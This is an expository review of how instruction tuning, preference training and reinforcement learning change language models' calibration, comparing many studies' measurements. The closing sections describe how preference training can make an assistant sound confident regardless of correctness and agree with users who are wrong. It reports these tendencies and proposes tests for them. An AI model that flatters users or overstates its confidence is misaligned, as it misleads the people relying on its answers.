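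Comparisons between base models and assistants can confuse the effect of training with that of prompt format, because developers normally give a base model plain text and an assistant a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two effects for six pairs of base models and assistants on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. On average, training added 0.131 to expected calibration error (ECE) and the template added another 0.027. The template had a larger effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The base version had an ECE of 0.066, while the assistant had an ECE of 0.118 with a plain prompt and 0.167 with the chat template, so about half of the total rise of 0.10 came from the template.

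Worked examples in the prompt also affect measured calibration. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) found that a base model given a multiple-choice question without examples often doesn't start its answer with a letter. Suppose it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Its raw confidence in A is only 0.20, but A's share of the four-letter total is 0.67. If A is right 65% of the time, the model looks badly underconfident when judged by raw confidence, but almost perfectly calibrated when judged by A's share. SFT that only taught the model to begin with a letter would then look like a large improvement in raw calibration. In the paper's tests, five worked examples largely removed the problem.

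ECE values from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and found an ECE of 0.005 for the base model and 0.059 for the assistant, far below the figures above. One likely reason is that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the model's confidence in all four options, not just its top choice. In both studies, the assistant is worse calibrated than the base model.

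Proskurina and colleagues also found that accuracy on MMLU barely differed between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B (59.6% and 59.7%), while ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.223. Greater confidence must account for almost all of that rise. Across three model pairs and three benchmarks, the ECE of token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, but the ECE of the models' stated numerical confidence fell in six. The same training can therefore worsen the calibration of one measure of confidence and improve that of another.

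Whether instruction tuning improves or worsens calibration can also depend on the task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions at sorting users' requests into categories. ECE was worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three. It roughly halved for Qwen2.5-7B, although Proskurina and colleagues had found the tuned version of that model worse calibrated on all three of their benchmarks. The request-sorting study only approximated confidence from free text, which may explain part of the difference.

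Most of these comparisons use finished assistants, many of which have also had preference training. They show that some part of post-training usually harms calibration, but measuring the effect of SFT alone requires testing a model that has had no other post-training.

### Human-written and GPT-written answers

The most direct comparison of human-written and model-written demonstrations is still the 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, separately on each kind. The human-written set was 11,000 English question-and-answer pairs from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote both the questions and the answers. The model-written set was Alpaca, 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks. They sampled the sets to the same size and trained for three passes, or epochs, over each. With 128 examples per update, each model received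 fewer than 260 updates.

They then measured confidence from token probabilities on three tasks:

- predicting the next token at a random position in general text of the kind used for pretraining
- predicting the first token of a name in a passage from Wikipedia, as a test of factual recall
- answering MMLU questions after five worked examples.

Fine-tuning on either set harmed calibration in most settings, and ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA itself after one epoch, but its ECE rose quickly over the next two. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first became better at following instructions. Learning to answer with a letter could produce the same pattern, although the five worked examples should already have shown the model how to answer. Accuracy stayed broadly stable across training settings,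 so the differences in ECE mostly reflect differences in confidence.

More epochs of fine-tuning made calibration worse in almost every run. Longer pretraining generally improved calibration or left it steady in Pythia, a separate family of base models, so long training is not harmful in itself. Zhu and colleagues point to the small size of the instruction sets, which fits the previous section's account of memorisation.

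Calibration also depended on the fine-tuning method. It was better on all three tasks with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to some of its layers. With LoRA, extra epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001. Even Alpaca with LoRA improved on LLaMA's MMLU calibration in the first epoch.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further harm to calibration over three epochs. Three features of the experiment weaken it as evidence that preference training doesn't harm calibration. They used LoRA for this stage, and LoRA had already limited the damage from SFT. GPT-4 ranked the answers used to train the reward model, so any preference human raters have for confident prose had no direct influence. The starting model was also already miscalibrated, which left less room for further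 harm. They conclude only that RLHF "might not do further harm" to a model that has already had instruction tuning.

### Whether authorship explains the difference

Zhu and colleagues attribute OpenAssistant's advantage to its diversity. They converted the answers in both datasets into numerical representations of meaning (embeddings) and plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE. The OpenAssistant answers spread evenly across the plot, while the Alpaca answers formed clusters. Zhu and colleagues describe the diversity explanation as mostly intuition, and the plot adds little support because t-SNE is designed to keep similar items close together and can distort how dense or far apart groups are. They also didn't vary diversity while holding other things constant.

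The sets differed in more than authorship. Thousands of volunteers chose the topics for OpenAssistant, and many wrote in a personal or emotional style. The Alpaca prompts derive from 175 tasks and are similar in form. If a model had answered the OpenAssistant prompts, or people had answered the Alpaca prompts, the result might have turned out to depend on the prompts rather than on who wrote the answers.

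Later results show that authorship can't be the whole explanation. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three base models on three sets of demonstrations. In the table, the number before each arrow is the ECE on MMLU after ordinary SFT, and the number after it is the ECE with label smoothing, a change to the loss explained in the next part.

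| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Models wrote the answers in both Alpaca and OpenHermes. Yet Mistral's ECE was almost twice as high after ordinary SFT on Alpaca as after ordinary SFT on OpenHermes, and Llama's was about three times as high. The choice of data hardly affected Gemma's ECE, which was far higher than that of the other two models in every case. The base model and some property of the data other than authorship must account for these differences. That property could be size, since Alpaca is by far the smallest of the three datasets.

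No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between human-written and model-written chat answers with calibration as the outcome, whether on OpenAssistant, No Robots or Dolly, another human-written set. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, where they varied the share of model-written examples in task data. When the model itself had written 30% of the examples, ECE on mathematics problems rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while accuracy fell only from 24.1% to 23.8%. They conclude that calibration deteriorates before accuracy does, but another table in the paper lists accuracy under the same conditions as 19.3%, which would mean that both deteriorated together. They also deliberately left wrong examples in the generated data, so the harm may come from errors rather than machine authorship.

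Other comparisons of human and model writing measure only task performance, but they show how much the form of an answer can matter. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) trained Mistral on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions, with either the dataset's own answers or answers from GPT-4o. The two versions scored about the same on reading comprehension, at 74.0% and 74.8%. On mathematics problems, the version trained on the dataset's answers scored 8.2% and the other 51.2%, probably because the dataset's answers are short phrases copied from a passage and contain no working. A comparison of calibration on those problems would have reflected this difference in accuracy more than the effect of human authorship. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) found that models performed better when people had written just 2.5% of the training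 examples than when all the examples were synthetic.

Training on model-written demonstrations can be expected to harm calibration somewhat. SFT copies the frequencies in its data, and a preference-trained model may answer A 99% of the time where people would split 70 to 30. A student trained on that model's answers would learn to answer A 99% of the time. This is a theoretical prediction, not a finding. A good test would collect several answers to each prompt from both people and a model, and match the two groups for length, format and correctness. Until someone runs such a test, developers have little basis for paying people to write demonstrations solely to improve calibration.

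### Smaller updates and label smoothing

Developers have better evidence about how to train than about who should write the data. The results on epochs and LoRA suggest that calibration suffers less when fine-tuning changes the model less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) provides similar evidence. In one setting, standard SFT worsened the Brier score of a model's stated confidence on TruthfulQA by 14.7 points, while a method that adjusts the learning rate according to the loss worsened it by 9.1. Lost accuracy may explain part of both changes, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

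A small update does not guarantee that calibration is preserved, though. *Continual Calibration* (2026) measured coverage. A developer sets a confidence threshold so that the answers above it include the right one 90% of the time, and coverage is how often they actually do. After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average coverage across six language tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.67, while its average accuracy changed by less than five percentage points. On one unrelated task, coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 while accuracy changed by only two points. The largest Llama 3 model in the study lost the most coverage. The proposed explanation is that large models concentrate their probabilities more sharply, so even an update as small as LoRA's can shift confidence without changing the answer. Any threshold set before fine-tuning should therefore be refitted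 afterwards. For Llama 3 8B, refitting on 1,000 new examples per task reduced the loss of coverage to 1.1 points.

Label smoothing changes the target of training instead. The ordinary loss rewards a model for giving each token of the demonstration a probability of 1. With a smoothing rate β, the target is

$$(1-\beta)\,\delta_y + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where δ_y is 1 for the demonstration's token and 0 for every other, and *K* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. At β = 0.1, the best probability for a token that the model has memorised is therefore slightly above 0.9. If the data divide 70 to 30 between two tokens, the best probabilities become about 0.63 and 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 scattered over the rest of the vocabulary.

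As the second case shows, label smoothing teaches a model to be less confident than its data justify, so it gives up the property that made cross-entropy attractive. It still helps in practice because fine-tuned models are usually overconfident. Huang and colleagues found lower ECE on MMLU with β = 0.1 in all nine combinations in the table, and accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Their results on a second benchmark, HellaSwag, need more caution because the figures for Mistral and Gemma after training on Alpaca are identical to the third decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

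Huang and colleagues also found that smoothing does little for some models. Its benefit was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model than for the 8-billion one, and smaller still for the 1-billion one. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, and that smoothing doesn't help an underconfident model. Gemma 2 2B is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, yet it gained the most in the table. They attribute this partly to a cap on the scores from which it computes its probabilities.

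Their explanation of why SFT harms calibration is less secure. It relies on a theorem that puts an upper bound on calibration error on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning tends to make a model's internal features more alike, which loosens the bound. A looser bound allows a larger error but does not show that one occurs.

### Why the theory and the results are compatible

These results seem to contradict the claim that SFT preserves calibration, but most of them fall outside the cases it covers. Zhu and colleagues trained on assistants' answers and tested on general text, names in Wikipedia and exam questions, like the developer in the earlier example who trains on emails and tests on medicine. They also made repeated passes over a small training set.

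He and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on a very simple multiple-choice task, finding the option that matches a given word, and then tested it on MMLU. Before fine-tuning, the model already got about 70% of the simple task right. In one version, the loss covered only the opening bracket of an answer such as "(A)", so the model learned the format but nothing about which option to choose. Its accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU stayed close to those of the base model given worked examples. When the loss covered only the letter, or both the bracket and the letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU.

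The letters in this experiment were correct, so correct demonstrations don't protect calibration on other tasks. This is plausibly because the matching task has an obvious answer. Near-certainty is justified there, but a model that learns it may be just as certain about a hard question in law or medicine.

SFT can make a model's confidence more useful on the task that the demonstrations come from. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models on the answers to three tasks and measured how well the average token probability separated good answers from bad ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.09 to 0.37 for translation and from 0.06 to 0.35 for reading comprehension. This scale measures only the order of the confidences, so a model could score well and still be overconfident throughout, but these gains are the kind one would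 expect if SFT taught the model how often it is right. On mathematics problems the score stayed near zero, which fits the argument that a model can't foresee the answer to a long calculation when it begins to write.

Training on assistant-style prose doesn't always harm calibration either. He et al. found that the SFT checkpoint of Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B, kept the base model's calibration on MMLU. In the other recipe they followed stage by stage, which started from LLaMA-7B, confidence rose during SFT. A developer can't tell in advance which of these a new run will resemble, so they need to compare checkpoints on both held-out examples of the tasks in the demonstrations and tasks that users will bring but the demonstrations leave out.

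## Calibration after preference training

Preference training starts from an SFT checkpoint that may already be well or badly calibrated. The formula for preference training's optimum predicts that the model will become overconfident. But real training stops short of that optimum, and most calibration tests use exam questions that the reward model never scored, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

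### The first measurements

One of the earliest results comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed all the options with letters beside them. In a brief side experiment, models that had also been through RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem, and the same value worked on three different sets of questions.

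With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%, and one of 90% to 71%. If this adjustment restores calibration, RLHF must have changed the model's probabilities much as lowering the temperature would. Kadavath and colleagues point to a similar result in earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models had bias scores close to those of an ordinary language model at a lower temperature.

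At its theoretical optimum, preference training doesn't necessarily change a model's probabilities in the way a temperature change would. A temperature change multiplies the logarithm of the odds between any two answers by the same number, whereas preference training multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the raters' preferences. The two have the same effect only if raters favour the answers the model already favours, and favour them more strongly when the model is more confident.

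If training raised a 70% answer to 89% and a 90% answer to 99.6%, the effect would look like a temperature cut, which a temperature of 2.5 would reverse. At β = 0.1, this happens if raters prefer the first answer 53% of the time and the second 58% of the time. Such slight preferences are plausible, because raters tend to prefer correct answers and base models tend to give them higher probabilities. But if raters often prefer an answer to which the base model gave a low probability, no single temperature can restore the original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause such distortions.

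OpenAI made the problem widely known in 2023 with its GPT-4 technical report, which plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. The plots don't separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF.

### Mis-scaled confidence and lost information

If changing the temperature can fix a model's calibration, its probabilities still contain the information a user needs, but on the wrong scale. ECE can't distinguish this case from one where the information is lost, whereas AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

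Suppose a model assigns confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to its three right answers, and 0.7 and 0.5 to its two wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Suppose training then raises the confidences of the right answers to 0.999, 0.99 and 0.97, and those of the wrong answers to 0.98 and 0.95. The average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.98, while accuracy stays at 60%. The model is now badly overconfident, but the order of the answers is the same, so the AUROC is unchanged. A developer with enough test questions could work out that a confidence of 0.97 now corresponds to an earlier confidence of 0.6. If training had instead raised all five confidences to 0.98, the average would be about the same, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and no rescaling could separate the right answers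 from the wrong ones.

Developers can easily correct mis-scaled confidence after training, but recovering lost information requires another method, such as further training or a different way of measuring the model's confidence.

### An experiment with human demonstrations and human preferences

Few studies of calibration use both human-written demonstrations and human preferences. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) came close in *SuperHF*, although their main aim was to find a simpler replacement for RLHF. They fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-7B on 12,379 human-written demonstrations from Dolly. They then applied RLHF, with a reward model trained on human preferences, to both the original model and the fine-tuned copy.

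SuperHF uses the same kind of reward model without reinforcement learning. The language model generates 16 answers, the reward model picks the best, and the language model learns to imitate it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from the starting model, and the process then repeats.

The probabilities of all four options on MMLU questions were sorted into ten bins. Calibration error is the mean squared distance between these bins and the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The table also gives the square root of each value, which is easier to read as a typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

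| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 (14.6 points) | 0.0162 (12.7 points) | 0.0158 (12.6 points) |
| LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on Dolly | 0.0081 (9.0 points) | 0.0102 (10.1 points) | 0.0050 (7.1 points) |

Fine-tuning on human demonstrations improved calibration substantially, and RLHF then reversed a small part of the gain. The theory predicts this pattern, but RLHF worsened calibration by about one percentage point on one benchmark, which is weak evidence. The measure also compares the plotted bins with the diagonal, so a bin with few answers can strongly affect it.

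RLHF appears to have helped when it started from plain LLaMA, but that run is weak evidence about the effects of preference training because it didn't significantly raise the reward, so the model learned little from the preferences. RLHF was also difficult to tune. Across Mukobi and colleagues' trial runs with different settings, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward.

Starting from the Dolly model, SuperHF reached a higher reward than RLHF and was also better calibrated, so weaker optimisation can't explain the difference in calibration. Learning from a reward model therefore doesn't have to damage calibration. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss may explain SuperHF's better calibration.

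That explanation is incomplete, because cross-entropy makes a model match the frequencies in its training data, and here the data are the answers that the reward model ranked first. If the reward model often ranks a wrong answer first, SuperHF trains the model to give that answer more often. The supervised loss also didn't prevent collapse on its own, since the model's answers to different prompts became very similar in a run without the penalty. The penalty may therefore contribute as much as the loss.

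### One model at successive stages

The most direct way to isolate the effect of preference training is to test the same model just before and just after it. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral-7B. They compared the base model, a version trained only with SFT, and a version trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and both of the others were better calibrated than it was.

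They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, after five worked examples, and grouping the answers by meaning. He et al. had earlier used the probabilities of answer letters and found that the SFT version of Zephyr kept the base model's calibration on MMLU. SFT therefore did little harm to this model's calibration under two quite different measures of confidence, while DPO did much more harm under the sampling measure.

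Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF did no significant further harm doesn't contradict the Zephyr result, because it came from a LoRA run on a model that SFT had already miscalibrated. But Zephyr is a single line of models, and its developers used other models both to write the demonstrations and to judge the preference pairs. The comparison separates the effects of SFT from those of DPO as open developers practise them, but it can't show how training on human raters' preferences would have affected the same checkpoint.

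Nakkiran and colleagues also ran more than 650 evaluations across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many of the instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Larger and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than smaller, less accurate ones.

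Xiao, Hou and colleagues report large calibration errors for four fully trained assistants. They tested each assistant on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other question sets, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

| Model | Training after the base model | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SFT, DPO | 0.201 | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | SFT, DPO | 0.195 | 62.3% |
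| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, DPO | 0.156 | 62.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | SFT only | 0.142 | 43.4% |

The paper counts Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its appendix describes Vicuna as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so Vicuna's ECE of 0.142 is evidence that SFT alone can leave a model badly calibrated. The conversations were mostly with ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, so Vicuna may have learned some of its overconfidence by imitating ChatGPT.

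The Tülu model may also be mislabelled. The paper describes it as a DPO model, but the appendix links to the final Tülu 3 release, which was trained with RLVR after DPO. If Xiao and colleagues tested that release, its ECE reflects both stages.

They also chose these four models partly because they were poorly calibrated. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B because its training stages were unclear and its calibration was decent in their tests. The range from 0.142 to 0.201 therefore shouldn't serve as an estimate for assistants in general.

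In their baseline experiments, Xiao and colleagues found that rescaling these models' logits removed much of the calibration error. They fitted a single temperature to each model, as Kadavath and colleagues had done for theirs. This cut the ECE from 0.195 to 0.113 for the Tülu model, from 0.156 to 0.067 for OLMo 2 and from 0.201 to 0.080 for Mistral.

But the right temperature depended on the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, adjusting the temperature lowered OLMo 2's ECE only from 0.133 to 0.116. Kadavath and colleagues' models needed the same correction on three sets of questions, but these newer models apparently needed different ones. A developer who corrects the temperature on one kind of question should test the result on others. The remaining error doesn't prove that information was lost, since a more flexible correction might remove it. AUROC would help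 to settle this, but Xiao and colleagues don't report it.

### Three objectives on the same data

Comparisons between finished models mix the effects of the training method with those of the data. Training copies of one model with different methods on the same examples separates these effects better.

In theory, SFT and preference training should affect calibration very differently. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of the questions that look alike to a model, B is the right answer to the rest, and the model already gives A a probability of 70%. SFT on the correct answers would leave that probability unchanged. In DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, A would be preferred in 70% of the pairs, and at β = 0.1 the optimal model would give A a probability of 99.99%. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, would raise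 the probability to 100%. All three models would choose A and be right 70% of the time, but only the SFT model's confidence would match its accuracy.

Xie and colleagues ran such a comparison on Alibaba's assistant Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained it with each method for 1,600 steps on data from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, trivia and school mathematics. For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

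| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly the best of the three for calibration. On average, GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, while GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and DPO lowered it by 0.021. These averages are less negative than the abstract's claim that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability".

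Most of the improvement in ECE after GRPO probably came from better accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout and its confidence stays the same, each percentage point of extra accuracy lowers its ECE by 0.01. GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points, which would account for 0.024 of the 0.028 fall in ECE. DPO raised accuracy by 3.1 points, which would account for 0.031 of the 0.046 fall. For SFT, the gain in accuracy explains only about 0.04 of the 0.129 fall, so the rest must come from a change in confidence. On trivia questions without supporting documents, SFT lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.050 even though accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

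The drop in AUROC after DPO comes almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks hardly changed. The DPO model got about 94% of the GSM8K problems right, so its AUROC there depends on a small number of wrong answers. The drop is a warning sign, but it is weak evidence that DPO generally destroys information about correctness.

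The experiment favours SFT in two ways. For open-ended questions, Xie and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data included this kind of question for every task, so the SFT model was trained directly to judge its own answers. The test questions also came from the same tasks as the training data, where SFT should produce good calibration according to the cross-entropy argument.

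Qwen3's developers had also already trained the starting model with reinforcement learning, using GRPO in the last stage. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair the calibration of such a model and that more GRPO does not. It doesn't measure how much GRPO or DPO would worsen the calibration of an SFT checkpoint that was well calibrated to begin with.

The mathematics data also bear on who should write demonstrations. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the original, human-written GSM8K solutions, its accuracy on these problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead trained it on its own correct solutions, accuracy rose to 94.6%. They used the model's correct solutions for the main comparison, so the SFT result in the table partly reflects training on model-written text.

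### What extreme confidence does to a working system

Xie and colleagues also tested the confidence scores in a system that answers trivia questions and looks up documents only when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. With the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 21.5% to 30.6%, so only about 9% of its answers had a confidence between those values. Around 69% had a confidence of at least 0.90, although the model answered only 54% of the questions correctly without documents.

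The threshold was therefore almost useless as a control after preference training. After SFT, by contrast, raising it from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the share of lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could choose how much to spend on them.

The difference was smaller when the two models looked up documents about equally often. Lookups on 21.5% of questions raised the original model's accuracy by 7.9 points, and lookups on 19.4% raised the SFT model's by 8.3 points. The original model's confidence scores were still useful for identifying many of the questions on which it needed help. Its AUROC of 0.829 on these questions also suggests that the scores were wrong in their scale more than in their ranking of the questions.

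Miscalibration also varies widely between tasks. GLM-4 9B, one of five released assistants that Xie and colleagues measured, had an ECE of 0.016 when choosing between sentence endings but 0.315 when judging its own answers to trivia questions. A single calibration figure for an assistant can hide such a difference.

### Reinforcement learning with correct answers as the reward

Much of the final training of many recent models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR removes one source of overconfidence, because raters can't reward a wrong answer that sounds good, but it still maximises an average reward, which can also make a model overconfident.

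In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared RLVR with SFT on three sizes of Qwen3. In one experiment, they trained each model on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. SFT trained the model to give the correct letter immediately. RLVR, again with GRPO, let the model reason first and rewarded it if the final letter was correct. The table gives accuracy and ECE on held-out questions from the same dataset.

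| Model | Before | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |

At every size, the models trained with RLVR were more accurate than those trained with SFT but less well calibrated. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 97% before training to 98% after RLVR in the smallest model, and from 97% to nearly 99% in the largest. RLVR lowered ECE only because the models were right more often. Yaldiz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the distribution of confidence scores, which stayed clustered near 1.

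The advantage of SFT mostly carried over to new data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that the models hadn't trained on, the smallest model had an ECE of 0.046 after SFT and 0.115 after RLVR. For the largest model, the difference nearly vanished, at 0.043 and 0.049. After RLVR, that model answered 94% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most six percentage points. High accuracy can therefore hide a tendency toward extreme confidence that becomes a problem on harder questions.

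Yaldiz and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, as many developers now do, so this was a severe test of reinforcement learning. Their starting models were already very overconfident, which limited how much worse their calibration could become.

Neither Yaldiz and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues compared human demonstrations with human preferences. In SFT, the models learned from correct labels or from solutions checked for correctness. For comparison, Yaldiz and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and Xie and colleagues applied GRPO and DPO to the same benchmark data. Both studies are good evidence that the training objective affects confidence when the information about which answers are correct stays the same. A developer who runs SFT on ordinary chat answers shouldn't expect the improvements in these tables.

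### Confidence after a chain of reasoning

Another complication in the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues is that only the RLVR model reasoned before it answered. They took the probability of the final letter as the model's confidence, but that probability depends on everything the model has already written. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the next letter is almost certain to be B.

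Suppose a model attempts the same question ten times, reasoning its way to B in seven attempts and to C in three. If it gives the final letter a probability of 0.99 each time, that probability measures how faithfully the model copies the conclusion of its reasoning. It doesn't reflect the disagreement between attempts, which suggests a confidence of 0.7 in B.

Yaldiz and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning could avoid this by favouring lines of reasoning that end with a more suitable probability. They sampled 64 answers per question from the models before training and checked the probability of the final letter in each. They concluded that reinforcement learning had no calibrated examples to build on. Reinforcement learning can make an existing kind of answer more common, but it can do little if the model never produces that kind.

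Nakkiran and colleagues had models reason through each GSM8K problem many times and measured confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. Both base and instruction-tuned models were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even though many attempts went wrong in different ways. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 are scattered, the measured confidence is only 60%. On harder, competition-level problems, the base models were still underconfident, but the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

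A reasoning model can therefore look overconfident when confidence is measured by the probability of its final answer letter, but underconfident when it is measured by repeated sampling. Base models showed the same underconfidence, so the reasoning itself must be partly responsible, not only the training after SFT.

### Confidence put into words

Preference training can directly change whether an assistant writes "It was 1912" or "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure", because the wording is part of what raters and reward models judge.

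In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that human raters tend to dislike answers that express uncertainty. The same year, Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, whether right or wrong. The second finding is more worrying for training, because training optimises the model for the reward model's score many thousands of times.

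A small bias among raters could remove most of a model's hedging. Suppose that an SFT model hedges on half of the questions it is unsure about and on 5% of those it is sure about. Raters prefer the confident wording 60% of the time, regardless of whether the answer is right. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of confident wording by 57.7. The model would then hedge on fewer than 2% of the questions it is unsure about and on about 0.1% of the others. A hedge would still be a sign of doubt, but users could infer almost nothing from its absence, because the model would sound certain nearly all the time.

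The outcome would be different if raters checked the facts. If a confident answer earned one point when right and lost three when wrong, while a hedged answer earned nothing, a model would score best by sounding confident only when its answer had more than a 75% chance of being right. A hedge would then indicate a chance of 75% or less. Raters who can't check an answer can't apply this rule, so they are left to judge the answer's tone.

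*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that when models trained with RLHF were asked how likely their answers were to be right, their stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to those answers. However, the study compared the two measures after RLHF but did not measure either one before it. Stated confidence could have been better calibrated only because RLHF had damaged the probabilities more.

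Proskurina and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models comes closer to a before-and-after test. In the tuned models, stated confidence was often better calibrated while token probabilities were worse calibrated. Base models have had little practice at answering a request for a percentage, so part of the improvement in stated confidence may come from learning to follow the instruction. The tuned models had also been through several stages of training, and the comparison doesn't show which stage helped.

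Asking a model for a number also tests something different from observing how it expresses confidence unprompted. A model might say it is "about 60%" confident in an answer when asked, yet state that answer without hedging in ordinary conversation. Raters usually judge ordinary conversation, so any preference for confident wording would mainly affect how the model speaks there. To measure how preference training has changed stated confidence, a developer should put the same questions to the SFT checkpoint and the finished model, once with a request for a number and once without.

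## How preference data can reward agreement

Raters judge how an answer treats the user's view as well as how confident it sounds. If they tend to choose answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong, preference training can make a model more sycophantic. A developer can look for this tendency before training, in both the raters' choices and a reward model's scores.

### Checking the data and the reward model

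In the basic test, the user states a view in each prompt, and one answer endorses it while another disputes it. The answers should match in length, tone and detail, so that little besides agreement can explain a preference. Raters then choose between them, or the reward model scores both. Some of the views should be correct, because endorsing those is the right response.

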